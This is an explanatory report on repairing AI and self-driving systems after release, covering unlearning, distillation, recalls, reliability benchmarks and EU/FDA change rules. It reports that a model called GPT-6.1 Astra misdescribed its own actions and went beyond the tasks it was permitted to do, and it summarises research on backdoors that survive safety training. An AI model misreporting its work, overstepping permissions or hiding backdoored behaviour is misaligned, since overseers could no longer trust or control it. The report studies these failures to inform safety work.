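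Pretrained behaviour usually lasts longer than behaviour added later, and the size of the training dataset may explain why. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Ji and colleagues (2025) found that further fine-tuning quickly erases what earlier fine-tuning taught, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which the damage further training does to alignment is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset used to teach that alignment. If that is right, behaviour added later would also last longer if it were taught with more data, although a developer might not want to pay for that.

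How a developer presents the data could also matter. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends scattering specialised material among general text during pretraining, so that no batch is mostly specialised. This is meant to make the model generalise from the material instead of memorising it.

### A new model taught by the repaired one

If a developer discovers the problem after pretraining and unlearning only hides it, distillation is an option between repairing the old model and starting again. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies commonly use it to make a smaller or cheaper model.

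Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, applied an unlearning method to a model so that it no longer showed an unwanted ability, then trained a second model, starting from random weights, to imitate the first. The second model learned the wanted behaviour without the unwanted ability, and fine-tuning couldn't easily bring that ability back. Because the second model learns from the first one's outputs, it doesn't pick up knowledge that those outputs never reveal, such as knowledge about weapons, even if that knowledge remains in the first model's weights.

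In another of their experiments, they took a model that had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate one that had never had it. That is about as good a method of removing knowledge by further training as anyone could design, yet a few steps of fine-tuning restored the knowledge. The same kind of training did work on a model with new weights, which supports the view that some faults stay in a model until somebody trains a replacement. But the developer can train that replacement after discovering the fault, using the faulty model as its teacher and without first cleaning the original training data.

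Lee and colleagues also tried adding noise to a copy of the repaired model's weights and using that copy as the student, so that the student wouldn't start from scratch. More noise should remove more of the old learning, but the student presumably then needs more training to recover its useful abilities.

The evidence comes from models with at most 500 million weights, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the attacks on them lasted no more than 500 steps. A student model can also fail to learn things the developer wanted to keep. *Beyond Safe Data* cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which distillation made models less safe. For example, if the teacher's sample answers include few refusals, the student has little chance to learn to refuse.

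Developers can work on safety both in pretraining and in later training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developer filtered harmful content and personal data out of the pretraining text. The developer then trained one version of the model for ability and another for safety, and combined them through distillation.

### Training on attacks

Some properties have a price whenever a developer adds them. Adversarial training makes a model practise on inputs altered to fool it. For an image classifier, the usual aim is to find weights $w$ that minimise

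$$\text{average over images of}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(w;\,x+\delta,\,y),$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the error, and $\delta$ a change no larger than $\epsilon$. At each step, the training software searches for the small change that does the most harm, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. The search makes training slower, and the classifier may become worse on ordinary images.

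A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a classifier can tell cats from dogs by their outline, which is right 90% of the time, or by the fine texture of their fur, which is right 98% of the time. An attacker can alter the texture without anyone noticing but can't alter the outline. Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on texture and fails on every attacked image. Adversarial training produces one that relies on the outline and gets 90% right with or without an attack.

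If attackers supply a share $a$ of the images, the texture classifier is right on $0.98(1-a)$ of them. The two are equally reliable when

$$0.98(1-a) = 0.90, \qquad a \approx 8\%.$$

Below that share of attacked inputs, adversarial training makes the system less reliable on average. A bank that checks identity photographs might still want it, because the attacked images are the ones that cost the bank money. Real classifiers combine many cues, so the loss of ordinary accuracy varies with the network, the data and the size of the changes the network has to withstand. Randomized smoothing also reduces ordinary accuracy to some extent.

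Developers can use adversarial training from the start or add it to a pretrained model. O'Brien and colleagues added it during fine-tuning, disturbing a language model's internal activity to draw out unwanted behaviour and then training against that behaviour. Combining this method with circuit breaking worked about as well overall as circuit breaking alone, though the combination resisted some hostile prompts better. It withstood further fine-tuning much less well than filtering the pretraining data did.

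Training a model against attacks also may not remove a failure that those attacks don't trigger. *Beyond Safe Data* cites Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who deliberately gave models backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular cue. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

### Errors in a model with perfect data

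Kalai and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the ordinary goals of training lead models to make errors even when the pretraining data contains none. They asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

Facts without a pattern are the easiest case to understand. A model that has seen enough sums can work out a new one, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Suppose a perfectly accurate collection of text mentions birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears only once. A standard statistical estimate, named after Good and Turing, takes the share of one-off mentions as the chance that the next mention will concern somebody new:

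$$\frac{2{,}000}{10{,}000} = 20\%.$$

If customers ask about people in the same proportions, about a fifth of their questions will concern birthdays the model has never seen. A model that always names a date will get nearly all of those wrong. Cleaner data wouldn't help, since there was nothing wrong with the data. Fine-tuning could add particular birthdays but would leave the same problem for the rest. Letting the model search for documents helps when one contains the answer, but Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also applies to models with search.

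The model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that common ways of scoring models discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for saying "I don't know", a model loses nothing by guessing. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will tend to pick the one that guesses better.

A test can change the incentive by deducting $c$ points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is $p - c(1-p)$, and for abstaining it is zero. It should answer only if

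$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a deduction of three points, the threshold is 75%. A model that followed this rule perfectly would decline to guess a stranger's birthday but still give one that appeared many times in its training data. But to follow the rule, the model has to estimate roughly how likely it is to be right, which is a separate skill that can fail.

Abstention is a tendency, so a developer can try to teach it after pretraining. Chen and colleagues' automated agents closed only 39% of the gap on concealing uncertainty, which suggests that teaching abstention isn't easy, at least in small models. The disagreement about what counts as failure also applies to abstention, since a customer who needed a date would still have to go elsewhere.

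### GPT-6.1 Astra

Rewards can encourage an agent to overstep, much as scores encourage guessing. An agent rewarded for finishing a task may learn to carry on when it should have stopped to ask. OpenAI ran into this kind of conflict in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do complex work in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's programming tool, with less human help than earlier models.

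OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, didn't identify those evaluations in the account the Wall Street Journal published.

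Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that the model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less likely to slack off when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. Jain said safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

This is a reason not to assume that whatever a developer builds in before release will be reliable. OpenAI could learn from the previous model and change anything before customers saw the new one, but the new model was still worse on the measures used to decide on its release. The flaw may well have come from late training, since developers usually teach persistence on long tasks by reinforcement learning. In that case, filtering the pretraining data wouldn't have removed it. The pretraining experiments couldn't have revealed it either, because the small models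 Tice and colleagues used weren't capable of long tasks with tools and had to be tested on questions with two possible answers.

The decision is weaker evidence about whether repair works. OpenAI found that the model wasn't good enough for an October release, but more training might still make it good enough. Without published failure rates, outsiders can't tell how far it fell short. OpenAI could keep the same pretrained model and repeat the reinforcement learning with different rewards, or pretrain a new one. If the first approach produced a model that asked permission and still persisted with hard tasks, that would be better evidence for late repair than any experiment on a model with 7 billion weights, though the repair would still have come before any customer used the model.

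## What records of deployed systems show from version to version

Experiments can show what a fix to a model might achieve, but finding out whether systems become more reliable after deployment requires counting failures in service over several versions and recording how much people used each one. Self-driving cars provide useful evidence because US regulators make companies report some failures, then publish the companies' accounts of their remedies.

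### Disengagements per mile

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the 479 disengagements that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019, to see whether the rate had fallen. To allow for changes in mileage, they modelled the expected number of disengagements in month $t$ as

$$E[N_t] = x_t\,e^{\alpha + \beta t},$$

where $x_t$ is the number of miles driven that month, $\alpha$ sets the starting rate and $\beta$ is the trend. Each month multiplies the rate per mile by $e^\beta$, so a negative $\beta$ means fewer disengagements per mile. The mileages and 95% ranges below follow from their published figures.

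| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven (approx.) | Change in rate per month | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,700,000 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,280,000 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise's rate fell by 7% a month, which compounds to about 58% in a year. Pony AI's fell faster, but that estimate is based on only 43 events. Waymo and Zoox had no clear trend. Zoox drove so little that a real change could easily have gone unnoticed. Waymo had the lowest rate of the four and may have had less room to improve.

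The ranges would be narrower if Pan and colleagues had used the Poisson model, the simplest model of random counts, in which the variance equals the average. If a company expects nine disengagements in a month, that model puts most months between 6 and 12. Pony AI's counts had about three times the Poisson variance, which widens the range to roughly 4 to 14, and Waymo's had about twice. The extra variance may have arisen because disengagements came in clusters or because the companies changed their fleets and routes. Waymo's 2% fall looks like weak evidence of progress if this extra variance is ignored, but the data are easily consistent with no change once it is included. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting an improvement.

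Even for Cruise, the model can't show why the disengagement rate fell, because it includes only the month and the mileage, not the software release. Cruise's engineers may have retrained the models that recognise pedestrians, rewritten driving rules or fitted better sensors. The company may also have moved its tests to easier streets. Or its safety drivers may have grown to trust the cars and taken over less often, which would lower the rate while making the tests more dangerous. Pan and colleagues warn against pooling disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe.

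### Crashes compared with human drivers

These records are now mainly of historical interest. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. At that pace, they cover Waymo's entire mileage in the California data in about ten days. The cars also carry passengers without a safety driver to take over, so crashes are now the more useful measure.

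Waymo says that in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91% fewer crashes that cause serious injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) adds that independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

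This is encouraging evidence about how safe Waymo's cars are, but it compares them with human drivers and doesn't compare versions of the software with each other. The software could have improved, stayed the same or slowly got worse while the cars still crashed far less often than human drivers. An average over all versions can also hide a failure that one of them introduced.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

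Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software already had a feature to keep the cars from holding up public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the school bus and moved it on.

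This was a regression in a deployed system. The feature was old, but according to Waymo it caused this behaviour only after another part of the software changed. Engineers who tested the new prediction method by itself could easily have missed the problem.

Waymo released the new version widely in mid-September, and its monitoring picked up the earliest known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they would prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. It filed the recall in December, after every car had the fix. Waymo fixed the new software rather than going back to an earlier version, which is what OpenAI had done with GPT-4o. The November release also made other changes to how the cars behave near school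 buses, so an improvement couldn't be credited to any one change.

Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, issued between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is slightly under one citation per million miles. The true failure rate was higher, since the earliest known case didn't lead to a citation. Even so, testing before release might miss such a fault. At the citation rate, a tester would need more than three million miles of ordinary driving to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A test that placed cars behind stopped school buses would need far fewer, but somebody would have to think of running it after a change to the prediction software.

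Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he believed the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed, telling CBS News in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the company said it had fixed the problem. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is looking into further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

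Later in 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. At last report, both the NHTSA inquiry and the NTSB investigation were open.

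Most incidents came after the fix, but the period after it was also much longer, so the count alone doesn't show whether the fix worked. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the 8 school weeks before a fix and 18 in the 24 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the rate fell from 1.5 a week to 0.75. If the cars met the same number of stopped buses each week, the fix had an effectiveness of 0.5. Waymo's figure should be read with the same care, because its cars meet few school buses during the summer holidays. Neither side's statement includes how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, which is the most important number.

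There may also have been more than one failure mode. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in that city since May, so at least one apparently happened before the August release that Waymo blames. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that, in the incident that led to NHTSA's original investigation, Waymo said the car had approached from an angle at which it couldn't see the bus's lights or stop sign. It also reports that Waymo was already claiming improvements in October. A car that can't see the sign needs a different fix from one that detects it but moves anyway. If the later incidents happened mostly because cars couldn't see the sign, the November update may have fixed the fault it was written for but left children in danger from this one.

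The same uncertainty applies to a complaint from Austin's school district. According to The Robot Report, the district said that five of its first 19 cases came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would fix the problem. Since Waymo made changes at different times, those five cases may not be evidence against the update it finished installing on 17 November.

Another recall, in 2026, came after Waymo found that its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. The company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a software remedy, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. The restriction immediately reduced the danger by limiting where the cars could drive, but it did not make them better at recognising construction zones.

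### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed and steering, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA investigated crashes in which drivers apparently weren't watching, and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to have played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars on the grounds that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla didn't accept the regulator's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

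The remedy was a software update aimed mostly at the driver's behaviour. It made the warnings larger, checked the driver's attention more closely just after Autopilot came on, and set stricter requirements near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a setting that made it more obvious when a driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Because the failure involved a driver and a car together, an update that kept drivers attentive could prevent crashes even if it hardly changed the reliability of the driving software.

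By April 2024 NHTSA doubted that the update was working and opened an inquiry, which it described in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It had identified 20 crashes in cars with the update. Its follow-up letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), breaks them down:

- In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path.
- In six, it lost its grip on the road.
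- In five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the steering while the cruise control stayed on.

The agency also tested updated cars with the driver-facing camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began. The new setting for accidental steering was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while driving.

Tesla had meanwhile changed part of the remedy and released other updates, outside the recall, for cars that skidded on wet roads or crashed in turning lanes at high speed. A comparison of crashes before and after December 2023 would therefore combine the effects of several changes.

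Twenty crashes in updated cars show that the update didn't prevent every crash, but not whether it prevented most of them or none. To find out, NHTSA needed to know how far people had driven. In a letter, it asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the update, and for mileage without Autopilot. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted what percentage of crashes the new steering setting would prevent, and by how much the other updates had reduced crashes. With these figures, an investigator could begin to estimate how well the update worked, though the estimate would be imperfect because drivers who put off installing an update may also pay less attention on the road.

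By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how well the remedy works. It isn't clear whether NHTSA has since closed its inquiry into the remedy's effectiveness.

Closing an investigation doesn't necessarily show that a software update reduced a fault, because a regulator can reasonably leave a minor fault alone without knowing whether the fix worked. In April 2026 NHTSA ended an investigation of a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, after Tesla had issued several software updates. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, the agency cited the updates and the low frequency and severity of the incidents, and said that closing the case didn't mean there was no defect. In July it closed an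 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### Fifteen language models

For AI agents built on language models, the closest thing to a record across versions comes from laboratory tests. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers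 had found errors in the rest.

The researchers ran every task five times. They also rephrased the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats. They used the results to calculate twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Little improvement |
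| Robustness | Whether success survives tool faults, new formats and rephrased requests | Most models already cope with faults and formats; rephrasing still causes trouble for many |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures | Better match; better separation on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks set rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how serious that is | Markedly fewer violations in the newest models |

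The overall score combines the first three groups. Over the two years, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

The distinction between accuracy and consistency helps in planning a fix. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time on 100 tasks. One always solves the same 80 and fails the other 20. An airline using this agent can identify those 20 tasks and give them to its staff. The other agent has an 80% chance on every task, so it would solve a given task five times in a row only about a third of the time, and the airline would have no particular set of tasks to reassign.

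However, Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability apart from accuracy. A model that succeeds more often on the same tasks under the same conditions is more reliable by the usual engineering definition, so the rise in accuracy was itself a rise in reliability. The steadiness of the models' behavior and their ability to identify their own likely failures improved much less.

The measure of consistent outcomes also behaves oddly when a weak model improves. If an agent succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of its runs at a task, its score for that task is

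$$C = (2\hat p - 1)^2.$$

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. If it improves from one success in five runs to three, its score drops from 0.36 to 0.04, although most customers would prefer the new version. Consistency may therefore have improved little partly because some models moved from steady failure to occasional success. Rabanser and colleagues noticed a related effect on hard tasks, where some models were more consistent, probably because they nearly always failed. Such a shift doesn't explain why rephrasing an instruction still disrupts many models, or why some recent ones have become worse at predicting which GAIA tasks they will get wrong.

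These were mostly new releases, not old models with a fix added, so the result is a problem for the view that only design and training matter. If training a new model were enough to make it reliable, two years of new models should have produced consistent agents. The dimensions that improved were calibration (the match between confidence and success) and safety. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for these, though they can't confirm it from outside the companies. If they are right, developers get the properties they train for, and a new model trained for other goals may be as erratic as the old one.

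The study gives little evidence about repair after release, because it didn't follow one product through a series of fixes. It also used only one arrangement of prompts and tools for each set of tasks, chosen because it worked well. If a company had added better checks around the same models, its system might have improved more than the models did. Small differences between models also deserve little weight, because there were only 26 airline tasks and a language model judged the safety violations.

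### The record that would separate the views

According to Pan and colleagues, reliability researchers still lack a shared collection of the detailed failure records they recommend keeping. Existing collections of incident reports for AI agents can show what kinds of failure happen, but not how often, because nobody recorded how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

Waymo's recall report is more informative than most public documents. It gives the failure, the affected versions, the dates and the intended effect of the fix. But it omits the number of encounters with stopped buses and whether the update changed a learned model's weights or a rule that engineers had written. Without knowing what the update changed, readers couldn't tell which kind of change had worked, even from a perfect count of later failures.

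With the right record, an investigator could compare the old and new versions over the same weeks and estimate fix effectiveness as

$$d = 1 - \frac{F_{\text{new}}/E_{\text{new}}}{F_{\text{old}}/E_{\text{old}}},$$

where $F$ is the number of failures and $E$ is the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. Suppose each version of a car's software meets 20,000 stopped school buses, and the old version fails 30 times and the new one 9 times. Then $d$ is 0.7. Because the failures are so few, the 95% range runs from about 0.37 to 0.86, so even this record would leave it unclear whether the fix removed a third of the failures or most of them.

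The record would also have to include other kinds of failure, because the growth formula subtracts any new failures from the benefit of a fix. If a company counted only school-bus incidents, its record would not show whether the fix had made the cars hesitate in front of ambulances.

If many fixes were recorded this way, with the type of change noted for each, the rival views would imply different patterns in the failure rates. If only design and training mattered, failure rates should fall after full retraining and barely change after adjustments to prompts, filters or a small part of the weights. If reliability belongs to the whole system, new filters and tighter permissions should lower the rate even when the weights stay the same. Those who call every change a redesign would expect each kind of change to lower the rate in some cases and raise it in others, and Waymo's August release is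 one example of a change that raised it. The answer would probably differ between failure modes, so the record has to list them separately.

It is difficult to run both versions at once for long enough to compare them. Waymo installed the fix in stages in November, so old and new software were on the road together for up to twelve days. At the earlier rate of citations, the whole fleet would have received only about three in that time without any fix, far too few for a comparison. Leaving the fault in half the cars for longer would have been indefensible. The company could instead replay recorded encounters with school buses through both versions, but other road users in a replay can't react to what the car does.

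A chatbot developer can more easily measure whether a new version misquotes fares less often. It can randomly assign customers to the old or new version for a week, correct any wrong answers afterwards, and collect enough conversations to detect even a modest improvement. Companies can usually keep the results of such comparisons private. Pan and colleagues note that detailed field data often belong to companies, and call for industry to share more of them with researchers.

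## How regulators separate maintenance from a new design

When a company changes a product that a regulator has approved, somebody has to decide whether the approval covers the new version. The company can usually release the change straight away if it counts as maintenance, but may have to go through the approval process again if it makes a new product.

Regulators have to decide whether a change is maintenance or a new design before anyone has used the new version, so they can't base the decision on whether it fails less often. They rely on what they can check in advance, such as what the product is for, whether the change adds a risk, and whether the company announced the change when it first sought approval.

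### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools and many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements including accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

*Article 3* of the Act (point 23, on artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. *Recital 128*, as published by the European Commission, lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples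 of changes that may affect compliance.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European research centre, traces the idea to older EU product law, as set out in the Commission's "Blue Guide" to product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment by creating a new hazard or raising the risk. Software updates can count as maintenance as long as they don't affect compliance. An update that raised a model's accuracy from 92% to 96% would be a redesign in the engineering sense, but could be maintenance under the Blue Guide if the model complied with the rules before and after.

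CERRE applies the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification to the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the model on the last twelve months of applications, which could make it slightly more accurate for some demographic groups and less accurate for others. The retailer might instead lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provides, without changing the code or weights. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Whether each of these changes counts as a substantial modification depends partly on what the vendor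 wrote in its original assessment.

Article 43(4) of the Act covers systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed at the start and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe many possible changes in the first assessment. This makes the assessment harder but may save them from repeating it later.

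Many small updates could together make a large change that goes unnoticed when each is assessed separately. A model's accuracy would fall from 92% to 88.4% in a year if each monthly update lowered it by 0.3 percentage points. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though it also wants routine updates to stay outside the rules. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from leaving routine updates outside the rules, were among the members that gave support or input to the paper's series. CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

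These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification, so companies had no official list of changes that do or don't qualify.

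### When a modified model gets a new provider

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model an airline might license for its chatbot. The developer must document the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. If the airline fine-tunes the model, it may count as the provider of a new model and take on these duties.

The Commission answered this in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses the computation spent on the modification, $C_{\text{mod}}$, compared with the computation spent on training the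 original model:

$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}.$$

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if a company doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the developer used, it should use a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other model.

The threshold is very high for ordinary fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

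$$6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) \approx 6.3\times10^{24}$$

operations. If the airline fine-tunes all the weights on 15 million tokens of correct fare answers, it uses a millionth of that. To cross the threshold, it would have to train the model on about 5 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

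The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. The fine-tuning that made GPT-4o broadly malicious, or that undid most of Llama-2's refusals, would use far less than a third of the original computation. The Commission chose the one-third threshold to decide who owes which duties, so it would be hard to argue from it that such changes do not affect reliability.

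Whether a change creates a new model also depends on who makes it. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, the threshold applies only to companies further down the supply chain. When the original developer trains its model further, it is still the same model in law, however much computation the developer uses. If the original developer and a downstream company ran the same large training job on the same weights and got identical results, only the downstream company would therefore have made a new model in law.

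Most modifiers that cross the threshold take on duties only for what they changed. They must document the modification and summarise the data they added. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, those who modify models with systemic risk must instead meet all the duties that apply to such models and notify the Commission.

A company below the threshold can still become the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE gives the example of a firm that licenses a general chatbot and uses it to filter job applications with a prompt template. The firm hasn't changed any weights, but it has given the system a high-risk purpose, so it must have the recruiting tool assessed. The position is less clear if personnel staff merely use the chatbot to summarise CVs. The position is even less clear if an agent starts comparing candidates during a broader task, because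 nobody decided to use it for hiring.

### Changes agreed in advance with the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer must normally submit again before releasing a major change to the device's purpose or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its model every few months could spend much of its time waiting for FDA decisions.

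In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes ahead of time through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

A plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change, including whether it will happen automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a promise to "improve accuracy over time" would be too vague.

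The manufacturer must also provide a protocol for making and checking each change. The protocol covers where new data will come from, how the company will keep test data separate from training data, what will trigger retraining, which tests the new version must pass, and how users will learn about the update. If the new version fails a test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

Finally, an impact assessment compares the modified device with the original and weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It must also consider the changes' combined effects. Such an assessment could have helped OpenAI before its GPT-4o update, in which each change had looked beneficial on its own.

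If a change follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another submission, but it has to keep records of the change and its test results. The ordinary rules apply to any change the plan doesn't cover. Revising the plan generally requires a new submission, since otherwise a manufacturer could loosen its own tests.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a predetermined change control plan for future modifications, nearly three years before such plans appeared in law. The authorisation shows the FDA was willing to accept the method, but not whether later versions performed better.

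### A brain-scan model on a new scanner

Suppose a company sells a model that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. In the tests that supported its approval, the model found 92% of bleeds. A hospital then buys a new type of scanner, whose images are slightly sharper and noisier, and the model finds only 84% of bleeds in them. The company retrains the model on images from the new scanner, and it finds 92% again. A year later, the company retrains it to look for tumours as well.

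In Europe, the first retraining is probably not a substantial modification if the company planned for new scanners in its original assessment. CERRE reaches the same conclusion about a company that recalibrates a surgical risk model under a plan declared in advance. Without a plan, the company has to ask whether the retraining affects compliance with the accuracy and robustness requirements. It might, even though accuracy went up on the new scanner, because the model could have become worse on older scanners or for some groups of patients.

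A medical device also has to satisfy separate EU device rules. Industry groups had asked lawmakers to let those rules alone cover AI in devices, but the agreement of May 2026 didn't do so, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would apply the AI Act to such devices only to a limited extent. For now, the company faces two tests. A "substantial modification" under the AI Act isn't automatically the same as a "significant change" under the device rules, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, which summarises official guidance on how the two laws fit together. A good plan can help with both tests, because changes determined and assessed in advance shouldn't count as changes to the certified device either, according to RAPS's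 *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products*.

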